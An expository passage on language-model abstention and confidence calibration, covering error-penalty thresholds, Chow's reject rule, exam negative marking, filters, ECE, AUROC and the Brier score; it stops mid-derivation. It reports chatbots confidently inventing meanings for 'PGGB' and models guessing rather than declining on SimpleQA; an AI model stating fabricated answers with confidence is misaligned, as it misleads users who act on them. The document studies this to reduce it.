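# Confidence calibration and the option to abstain in language-model problem solving

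## What it means for a model to leave an answer empty

A language model is a program that continues text. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the model takes the user's question as the start of a text and writes what comes next. If it has no good answer, it can still write something that reads like one, or it can write that it doesn't know. Researchers call the second option *abstention*, or declining. Abstention is only useful if the system can roughly estimate which of its answers are likely to be right, and this estimate is called its *confidence*.

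### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a language model on a great deal of text rather than programming in the answers or the rules for finding them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model learns its own strategies for solving problems during training, and that its developers can't yet interpret most of them.

Training produces a function that takes some text and returns a probability for every *token* (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on "Paris". The program picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until it picks a marker that ends the answer. This process is called *sampling*. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if an answer takes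 two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, that exact wording has probability 0.72. Because the tokens are picked at random, asking the same question ten times may produce several different answers. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) use ten samples per question to estimate how the model's probability is spread across answers.

At this stage the model is an autocomplete, which developers then train further. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses, then from human feedback, and, in more recent practice, from problems whose solutions a program can check. This training changes the model's token probabilities a great deal, but the model still generates text by sampling one token at a time. Unless someone adds a search tool or a checker,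 nothing in that process compares the text with the world.

So why does the text stay fluent when the knowledge runs out? Mostly because fluency is much easier to learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast grammar and spelling, which follow patterns that recur all through the training text, with one-off facts such as a private person's birthday, which may appear once or never. Their example is an autocomplete that has to continue "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A date nearly always follows words like these, so the model produces a date. If the training text never mentioned the birthday, the model has no basis for picking one day over another, but the sentence comes out just as smooth. (To say that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that it reliably produces the right answer.)

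The same thing happens in finished chatbots. On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the letters, and described it as a fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were invented. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) introduced a real PGGB, the PanGenome Graph Builder, which is software for comparing many genomes at once.

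The three chatbots' replies clearly illustrate *hallucination*, a plausible falsehood stated with confidence, though a single question is not enough to measure anything. The chatbots should have left the answer empty, either by saying "I don't know" or by asking for context. ChatGPT came closest because it first acknowledged that the letters can stand for different things, but it then presented its invented meaning as one of the most common.

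### Confidence and abstention

In that definition of hallucination, "confidence" describes a tone of voice. DeepSeek's reply began "Of course!", which gave no indication of whether the rest was true. In the technical sense, confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its answer being correct. The system may express it in words ("fairly sure") or as a number (70%), or it may exist only as a signal inside the model that no user sees. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, represents it as a function *c*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1, where *x* is the question and *y* the answer. Confidence depends on the answer as well as the question. Asked when a film came out, a model can have confidence 0.9 that it was in the 2000s and 0.3 that it was in 2006.

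*Abstention* means giving no answer because the system judges that it lacks the answer or has not solved the problem. The system can include a separate program that discards an answer the model has already written.

The literature often uses "abstention" more broadly. Wen and colleagues define it as any refusal to answer, scored from 0 to 1 to allow for partial abstention. They say a system should abstain fully if any of three quantities is zero: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is, or how well the exchange fits human values. Their definition therefore includes safety refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude safety and policy refusals, but they count a reply as an abstention if it voices caveats or points out what is wrong with the question. Abstention rates from different papers may therefore measure very different things.

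The narrow sense has a big advantage for anyone who wants to put a value on declining: a reply that is empty in this sense can't be wrong about the question, because it makes no claim about it. Most of the replies that people confuse with it do make a claim, which could be false.

### What abstention is not

**Refusing a harmful request.** *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example of a request for a tutorial on picking a front door lock. A chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" may be able to write the tutorial, but its developers have trained it not to. Making it better at solving problems wouldn't change the reply.

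A refusal on safety grounds can use the same words as an honest "I can't answer that", and the two also look similar inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of six models (three models in two versions each) on 213 sets of matched prompts. A set might include a request for a fictional person's phone number, a request for a real person's private number, and a harmless counterpart to each. The shift from answering to refusing pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction. A simple classifier trained on activity from the safety cases also sorted the knowledge cases correctly 80 to 86% of the time. One trained on the knowledge cases sorted the safety cases correctly only 58 to 63% of the time,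 where chance is 50%, so the two kinds of refusal overlap only partly. The models were small, and the researchers kept only prompts on which all six behaved as intended, so results might differ in messier cases. Still, a developer who trains for more of one kind of refusal should probably check whether the other has changed too.

A hedged answer such as "Probably 1987" is still an answer, and it is wrong if the right year is 1989. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a model should write "I think" or "It might be" when it has a leading guess that may well be wrong, and "I don't know" or "I was unable to solve …" when it has no leading guess.

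The document's best example uses MD5 hashes. An MD5 hash is a 32-character string that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears in so many programming tutorials that a model may have memorized it, and it should then give the answer. For the hash of "gremlin", OpenAI wants the model to admit that it isn't sure and point to a tool that computes hashes. It counts "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash as a violation. This seems right, because a hedged guess is worth giving when a near miss would still help the reader. "Probably 1987" gives roughly the right decade even if the year is wrong, but a hash with one wrong character is useless.

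OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, so it can't be used to work out how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it is better than abstaining.

Sometimes a model should ask for missing information instead of answering. "Who's on the roster of the giants?" could refer to baseball in San Francisco, American football in New York or baseball in Japan, so a model may know all three rosters and still need to ask which team the user means. Kirichenko and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a dog's owner states the prescribed dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The calculation is simple, but only the owner can supply the weight. Replying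 only "I don't know" would be true but not much help. Under the Model Spec, a model shown a blurry photograph of a pill bottle should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. Guessing ibuprofen and replying "I can't answer that" both count as failures.

Baan and colleagues found that six models rarely asked for clarification or abstained by default. Even with their method for prompting these decisions, distinguishing when to ask from when to abstain remained hard. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

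A model may reply that a question has no answer. If a question assumes that leopards have wings, for example, a good reply is "Leopards don't have wings." Under the grading instructions in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), this reply counts as an abstention, but in the narrow sense it is an answer, and the model needs knowledge to give it. "Nobody knows" is also an answer in this sense, because it is a claim about the state of human knowledge. It can be false when "I don't know" would be true, for instance if someone has solved the problem since the model's training ended.

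### Why a model might have nothing to give

PGGB is an example of a fact the model doesn't have. Thinking longer won't produce it. A web search might find it, but would also fail for some facts, such as a birthday nobody has published.

A model may also leave an answer empty because the problem is too hard. One example in the Model Spec is a competition question about all the rectangular boxes with volume 23 and surface area 54, which asks for the smallest sphere that could hold any of them. The question includes all the information the model needs. The model may still fail to solve it, but it can only find that out by trying, and another hour of computing might produce a correct answer. OpenAI judges the reply partly by the effort made. If a model tries two approaches, admits that it couldn't solve the problem and offers to continue, that is a minor fault. Replying "This question is too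 hard for me" without an attempt is a violation, and so is giving a confident wrong solution.

A model may also leave an answer empty because the question is defective, which no amount of knowledge or effort by the model can fix. Most of the six kinds of question in AbstentionBench are defective in this way, with false premises or missing details, and none of the six is just a problem that is too hard.

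Real questions mix these causes. Baan and colleagues worked with 1,832 questions that people had typed into Google, more than half of them ambiguous. For example, "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has one answer for the record (Merry Clayton) and another for the tour (Lisa Fischer). When the researchers replaced the ambiguous questions with clear ones, the accuracy of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, while that of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Their main explanation for the smaller gain is that Qwen3-8B lacked the facts anyway. They also suspect that models sometimes stick to one interpretation even after the question has ruled it out.

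A model may sometimes have no way to tell the causes of an empty answer apart. Itai and colleagues use "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" as an example of a question beyond a model's knowledge, but no such novel exists, so more knowledge would not supply an author. A book that doesn't exist and a real book that the training text never mentioned could look much the same to a model. "I don't know that novel" is a safe reply in either case, unlike "There is no such novel," which is wrong if the book is real.

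### What an empty answer costs

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Out of every thousand questions, o4-mini got 206 right and 768 wrong and left 26 empty. GPT-5-mini got 160 right and 208 wrong and left 632 empty. o4-mini scores higher on the usual measure, the share of questions a model gets right, but it gave about twelve extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

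The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now got 218 in a thousand right and 767 wrong, while o4-mini got slightly fewer right, at 202. GPT-5-mini had therefore been no weaker than o4-mini on these questions, but had left some blank instead of guessing. Only about 9% of the answers it added were right.

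A developer who wants a more useful model can try to replace its wrong answers with right ones or with empty ones. Whether the option to decline is worth more than better solving depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues point out that this varies a lot, since a made-up acronym is less harmful than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

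## When declining is worth more than solving more problems

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an empty one earns 0 and a wrong one loses *L* points, where *L* is the *error penalty*. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Declining always earns 0, so answering is better when this expression is above 0, which happens when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). The fraction on the right is the *correctness threshold*, *t*.

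| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The same answer is worth giving in the top two rows but not in the bottom two. The first row is ordinary accuracy scoring, where even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right scores better on average than leaving the answer blank. The threshold rises more slowly as the penalty grows. Raising *L* from 9 to 12 only moves it from 90% to about 92%, so a rough estimate of a large penalty is usually good enough.

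Kalai and colleagues used these four penalties in their experiments, but described them to the models as partial credit. For example, a correct answer might earn 1, "I don't know" 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. This is equivalent to *L* = 3, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation derived it in 1957 for machines that read magnetic-ink numerals on business documents such as checks, and that could reject a smudged character instead of guessing. Chow assigned a loss to errors, rejections and correct readings, and proved that the expected loss is lowest when the machine rejects any character whose most likely reading has a probability below a fixed threshold. With losses of *L* for an error, 0 for a rejection and −1 for a correct reading, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). Chow's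 second paper, from 1970, describes how errors fall as rejections rise. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

### Negative marking in exams

Exams that take off marks for wrong answers use the same arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics competitions in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE.

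*NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) explains the usual formula, *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1), where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of choices per question. A student who gets 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-choice test, and leaves 13 blank, scores 25 − 12/4 = 22. The penalty is *L* = 1/(*C* − 1), which makes the threshold 1/*C*. A blind guess has the same chance of being right, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. A student who can rule out even one option should therefore guess. On fifteen four-choice questions with one option ruled out on each, guessing gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average, for a gain of 1⅔ points.

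Exam penalties for wrong answers are small, only a third of a point on a four-choice test. A wrong answer in an exam hurts nobody, so the penalty only has to cancel the expected gain from random guessing. The same penalty would be too small for a chatbot whose users act on its answers.

Students don't follow the rule very well. According to Frary, some leave questions blank out of timidity, or because they wrongly believe that random guessing will lower their score. In several studies, students who went back and answered the questions they had skipped did better than chance. Others are sure of something false and would do better to leave the question blank. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, from the testing organization ETS, lists "varying degrees of willingness to gamble" among the factors that weaken the mathematical model behind the formula. Two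 students who know the same amount can get different scores because one is bolder, and the same can happen with two language models.

### What a filter is worth in accuracy

The threshold rule applies to one answer at a time. A developer also decides whether to work on making a model solve more problems or on making it decline more of the problems it would get wrong. Comparing the value of these two improvements requires a common unit.

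Let *c* be the share of all questions that a system answers correctly and *e* the share it answers wrongly. Its average score is *c* − *L*·*e*. Now add a filter, meaning anything that discards some answers and leaves those questions empty. If it discards a fraction *r* of the errors and a fraction *f* of the correct answers, the score changes by

*L*·*r*·*e* − *f*·*c*.

Suppose the developer improves the model's solving instead, so that a share *d* of all questions moves from wrong to correct. Each of those questions gains 1 point and also avoids the penalty, so the score rises by (1 + *L*)·*d*. The filter and the improvement are worth the same when

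*d* = (*L*·*r*·*e* − *f*·*c*)/(1 + *L*).

If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, a filter that catches half of its errors and loses a tenth of its correct answers will discard 25 wrong answers and 5 right ones.

| Error penalty *L* | Change in score per 100 questions | Accuracy gain worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | none: the filter loses 5 points |
| 1 | +20 | 10 points |
| 3 | +70 | 17.5 points |
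| 9 | +220 | 22 points |

At *L* = 1, this fairly crude filter improves the score as much as raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would, but at *L* = 0 it lowers the score. Its value stays below 25 points of accuracy at any penalty because it catches only 25 errors.

The filter breaks even at *L* = 0.2, and the threshold rule gives the same figure. Of the 30 answers the filter discards, 5 are correct, or one in six, and a threshold of one in six corresponds to a penalty of 0.2. Discarding a batch of answers raises the score whenever the share of correct answers in it is below *t*.

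A stricter filter catches more errors, but it discards more correct answers for each additional error it catches. Chow noted in 1970 that the exchange of errors for rejections is "seldom one for one", and proved that, under the best rule, this exchange gets steadily worse as rejections increase. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) also concludes from Chow's result that returns diminish. With a penalty of 3, it is worth tightening the filter until the last answers it discards are 75% likely to be right, which means discarding three correct answers for each further error caught.

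Better solving and better declining also partly substitute for each other, so a developer who already has a good filter gains less from each extra problem solved. Without the filter, at *L* = 1, moving one question from wrong to correct adds 2 points. With the filter, it adds only 1.4 on average, if *r* and *f* stay the same, because the filter would have turned half of the wrong answers into blanks anyway and will remove a tenth of the new correct ones.

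### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Scoring these results with different penalties for wrong answers gives the following points per 100 questions.

| Error penalty *L* | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Extra accuracy o4-mini would need to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | none: it leads by 4.6 points |
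| 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | about 26 points |
| 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | about 41 points |
| 9 | −171.2 | −670.6 | about 50 points |

The models' ranking reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.08. o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a right one does good. At *L* = 1, o4-mini would have to more than double its accuracy, from 20.6% to about 46%, to match the other model, which solved fewer problems.

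At *L* = 1, though, both models do worse than a program that replies "I don't know" to every question, which would score 0. GPT-5-mini beats that program only at penalties below about 0.77, and o4-mini only below about 0.27, which is less than the penalty on a four-choice exam. GPT-5-mini declined far more often than o4-mini but still answered too many questions for a penalty of 1, since only 43% of its answers were right. However, neither model had been told the penalty for a wrong answer.

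An earlier run gave similar results. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini in its thinking mode got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong and left 52% unanswered, compared with 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04, and at *L* = 1 o4-mini would need about 24 more points of accuracy to match it.

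When the researchers told both models to guess, o4-mini lost its lead in accuracy, with 20.2% to GPT-5-mini's 21.8%. The two GPT-5-mini runs also show the effect of the model's own tendency to decline, though the estimate is rough because the runs used different instructions. The model's error rate was 76.7% when it guessed. If the guessing run shows what it would have answered without declining, then declining removed about 73% of its errors and 27% of its correct answers. At *L* = 1 that is worth about 25 points of accuracy, and it raises the score at any penalty above about 0.1.

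A filter outside the model can also withhold answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple one on four larger models. Each model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the system leaves the question blank. The table shows the filter's effect, calculated from the published scores, which are rounded to two decimals.

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Filter pays above *L* = | Accuracy gain worth the same at *L* = 1 |
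|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.5 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.2 | 11.5 points |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.4 | 9.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.3 | 3.5 points |

The filter caught about two thirds of the errors that the first three models made, but only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude had already left about a third of the questions blank, so the easiest errors to catch were probably gone. The filter lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it every time. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one, which the error penalty doesn't account for.

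### Who sets the penalty?

All of this depends on *L*, which can't be determined from the model or the question. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 preprint that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed scoring wrong answers "as negative as you want", with a target confidence that can change with the context. Whoever writes the test or deploys the model therefore has to choose *L*.

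If nobody states the penalty for a wrong answer, no model can be the best for everyone unless it is always right. A user should prefer o4-mini if their penalty is 0.05 and GPT-5-mini if it is 1. An open rubric avoids this problem by stating the penalty in the question, but real users seldom state one.

Even on a single question, some errors are worse than others. Chow pointed out in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. A single *L* averages over all the ways of being wrong, which is a weakness if the rare errors are the dangerous ones.

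Asking people for the threshold is probably easier than asking for the penalty, because many users could say how sure they'd want to be before acting, but few could say how many right answers it takes to make up for a wrong one. Someone who wants to be 90% sure has in effect chosen *L* = 9.

### Is an empty answer really worth 0?

Declining to answer is often not worth more than solving more problems, because it can waste the user's time or leave someone in an emergency without help. It can still be quite valuable if the question then goes to a person who knows the answer.

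The formula can handle this as long as *L* measures the right thing. What matters is how much worse a wrong answer is than a blank, compared with how much better a right answer is than a blank:

*L* = (value of a blank − value of a wrong answer)/(value of a right answer − value of a blank).

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −3. If a blank is worth 0, *L* is 3 and the threshold is 75%. If the matter is urgent and a blank is worth −1, *L* falls to 2/2 = 1 and the threshold falls to 50%. If a blank is as bad as a wrong answer, *L* is 0 and the system should always guess.

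Chow expected a rejected character to go to a second scan or manual inspection. If a clerk will then read it correctly, with a penalty of 0.2 for the extra work, a rejection is worth 0.8. *L* becomes 3.8/0.2 = 19, and the threshold rises to 95%. So a model should decline far more often when an expert is available to answer instead than when it works alone, even if its errors do no more harm.

Exams also usually score a blank answer as 0, which may be the wrong mark even for measuring students. *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a working paper summarized by the Paris School of Economics, found that the usual scoring methods, with and without penalties for wrong answers, set the mark for a blank inefficiently. In its simulations, tests using either method needed about 30% more questions on average to measure ability as accurately as a test scored with an efficient rule.

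### Guesses that are cheap to check

Some wrong answers do almost no harm because the user can spot them. If a model suggests two factors of a large number, the user can multiply them and see at once whether they are right. Someone who has forgotten a password can likewise try the model's guess.

Suppose checking an answer subtracts *k* from its value, the check never fails, and the user discards wrong answers. A right answer is then worth 1 − *k* and a wrong one −*k*, so the model should answer whenever *p* is greater than *k*. If *k* is 0.02, a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth having. When *k* is 0, *L* is also 0, and the option to decline adds nothing.

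This only works if users check. It also covers fewer cases than it might seem to, because the answers people most want from a model are often the ones they can't easily check. A long mathematical proof, for example, can take an expert days to read.

### Can the filter tell right from wrong?

A filter that discarded answers at random would have *r* equal to *f* and would shrink the score toward 0. If it discarded half of the answers, a score of 20 would become 10 and a score of −20 would become −10. It would help only when the score was negative, and declining every problem would then help more. A useful filter must discard a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers.

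Chow's proof assumes that the machine has the true probability of each reading. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these probabilities are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

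To follow the rule, a system only has to know whether an answer's probability of being correct is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. But a chatbot serves many people whose penalties for wrong answers imply different thresholds, so it needs reasonable estimates across most of the range.

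A model that accurately estimated its chance of being correct and followed the rule could not average less than 0, because it would answer only when its expected score was positive. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how they would score each reply. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the filter. They declined more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

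### Won't better models make this unnecessary?

One could reasonably argue that developers should concentrate on solving more problems, since a model that solves more also makes fewer errors. The exchange rate gives this argument some support. On a model that answers everything, the filter that catches half of the errors and loses a tenth of the correct answers stops being worth using once the model's accuracy passes 83% at *L* = 1, about 94% at *L* = 3, and about 98% at *L* = 9. Above those levels, a filter has to be more discriminating to break even. OpenAI also acknowledges that some models get close to 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA, which nearly eliminates their hallucinations there.

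OpenAI replies that accuracy will never reach 100% in real use because some questions, such as one about an unlisted birthday, have no answer that any model could find, regardless of its size or how well it searches or reasons. Kalai and colleagues add that a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since an accuracy score still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

Suppose 5% of questions are like this, and the model gets all the others right. If it guesses wrongly on that 5%, then at *L* = 9 it scores 95 − 45 = 50 points per 100 questions, whereas declining them would give it 95. Better solving can't recover the missing 45 points, because the model has already solved every solvable question.

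The reply seems right, but it only proves that the option to decline keeps some value. That value depends on the penalty and on the share of unanswerable questions, which could be tiny in one application and large in another. If that share were 0.1%, the option would be worth less than one point by the same calculation.

A model that solves more problems is also not necessarily better at judging its own answers. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

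## Calibration and discrimination: two properties of confidence

The threshold rule compares a system's confidence in an answer with *t*, so how well it works depends on the quality of that confidence. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. A model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time is poorly calibrated because its confidence is too high. *Discrimination* means that correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, so it is absent when both get the same numbers. A model can have either property without the other.

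### Calibration

The standard example comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers all the days for which a forecaster gave about a 30% chance of rain. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rained on about 30% of them, and the same goes for every other number the forecaster uses. For a language model, questions take the place of days and a correct answer takes the place of rain. The model is calibrated if, for every confidence *q* that it gives,

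P(correct | confidence = *q*) = *q*.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. One wrong answer given with 90% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since a calibrated model gets about a tenth of such answers wrong.

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of correct answers against stated confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on tests of knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and it was right on 85% of the questions where it gave that rating.

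*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, measures the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*(*b*)/*N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|,

where *N* is the number of answers, *n*(*b*) the number in bin *b*, and acc(*b*) and conf(*b*) the share correct and the average confidence in that bin.

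Suppose Model A answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, and 30 of those (60%) are right. It gives 80% confidence to the other 50, and 10 of those (20%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.6, which average to an ECE of 0.45. That is very poor compared with Dai and Wang's six models, which averaged between 0.08 and 0.17.

ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to half of its answers and gets 80% of them right, and assigns 80% confidence to the other half and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.2 if each confidence level has its own bin, but 0 if both share one bin, because the two errors cancel. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warns that the customary 15 equal bins can be too few for this reason. With too many bins, each holds only a handful of answers, and chance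 alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers, while *V-ECE* (2026) proposes replacing the bins with a trained classifier.

ECE is especially sensitive to the choice of bins for language models because they report so few distinct confidence values. In Dai and Wang's data, each model's three most common values covered 78 to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. The answers and confidences were identical each time, so a difference of a few hundredths between two published ECE figures may come only from the binning if they used different bins.

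### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. To draw the curve, a researcher lowers a confidence cutoff step by step and plots the share of correct answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

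Model A's 40 correct and 60 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 pairs and the lower in 200, and the other 1,000 are ties. Its AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 500)/2,400, or about 0.71, which is quite ordinary. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results and finds that most fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

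An overall AUROC can hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) collected answers and stated confidences from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. One model had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science. A filter based on that model's confidence would work well on the applied questions but discard science answers roughly at random.

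### How the two come apart

Model B assigns 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but every pair of answers is tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence is therefore useless for choosing which questions to skip. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day.

Model A solves fewer problems than Model B and has far worse calibration, but its confidence is repairable. A developer who grades a sample of its answers will find that "90%" means 60% and "80%" means 20%, and can substitute the true figures. The order of the answers doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. Here is how the models score per 100 questions when the error penalty is 1 and the threshold is therefore 50%:

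| System | Right | Wrong | Empty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original confidence | 40 | 60 | 0 | −20 |
| Model A, rescaled confidence | 30 | 20 | 50 | +10 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

After rescaling, Model A beats a model that solves ten more problems per hundred. Rescaling can't help Model B, because it reports the same confidence for every problem.

Real methods can differ in the same way. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) compared two ways of estimating GPT-4.1's confidence on SimpleQA. They discriminated about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.800 and 0.786, but the second was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.089 compared with 0.263 for the first.

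This suggests that discrimination matters more for declining to answer, because calibration is easier to fix. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues the opposite, that AUROC is less useful in deployment because a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC. The objection is fair when people see the raw numbers, since a user who wants to be 75% sure would act on Model A's "90%" answers, which are right only 60% of the time. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) treats both properties as vital for a similar reason. Rescaling also requires graded answers to questions like the ones the model will face, and a correction learned from history questions may be wrong for chemistry.

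A model that solves more problems doesn't necessarily have better discrimination. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four small models on trivia questions, using token probabilities as confidence. The most accurate, Gemma-2, got 63% right and had the lowest AUROC, 0.760. The least accurate, a version of Llama 3, got 48% right and had the highest, 0.847. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and on a second set of questions accuracy and the usefulness of the confidence signal had no correlation.

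Cacioli's study also shows how much these measures depend on the grading. An automatic grader missed 53% of one model's correct answers because it often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the grades, one model's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, and the study no longer found, as earlier versions had, that more accurate models always had less informative confidence.

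### The Brier score

Another weakness of ECE is that a model can get a perfect score without reporting its actual confidence in each answer. A model that is right half the time can report 50% for everything, like Model B, even if it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive to do this, because a forecaster's expected score is best when it reports its actual probability estimates.

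The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose a model believes that its answer has probability *p* of being right but reports *q*. Its expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on what the model reports, and the squared term is smallest when *q* = *p*. If the model's actual confidence is 70%, its expected score is 0.21 when it reports 70% and 0.30 when it reports 100%.

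Squaring is essential here. If the score were just the distance between *q* and *y*, the same model's expected score would be 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming 100%, so exaggerating would earn it a better score. Developers can also use proper scoring rules as training rewards, because these rules don't reward exaggeration.

The Brier score splits into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence, and let *a*(*b*) be the share correct in group *b* and *a* the share correct overall. Then

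Brier = Σ (*n*(*b*)/*N*)(*q*(*b*) − *a*(*b*))² − Σ (*n*(*b*)/*N*)(*a*(*b*) − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

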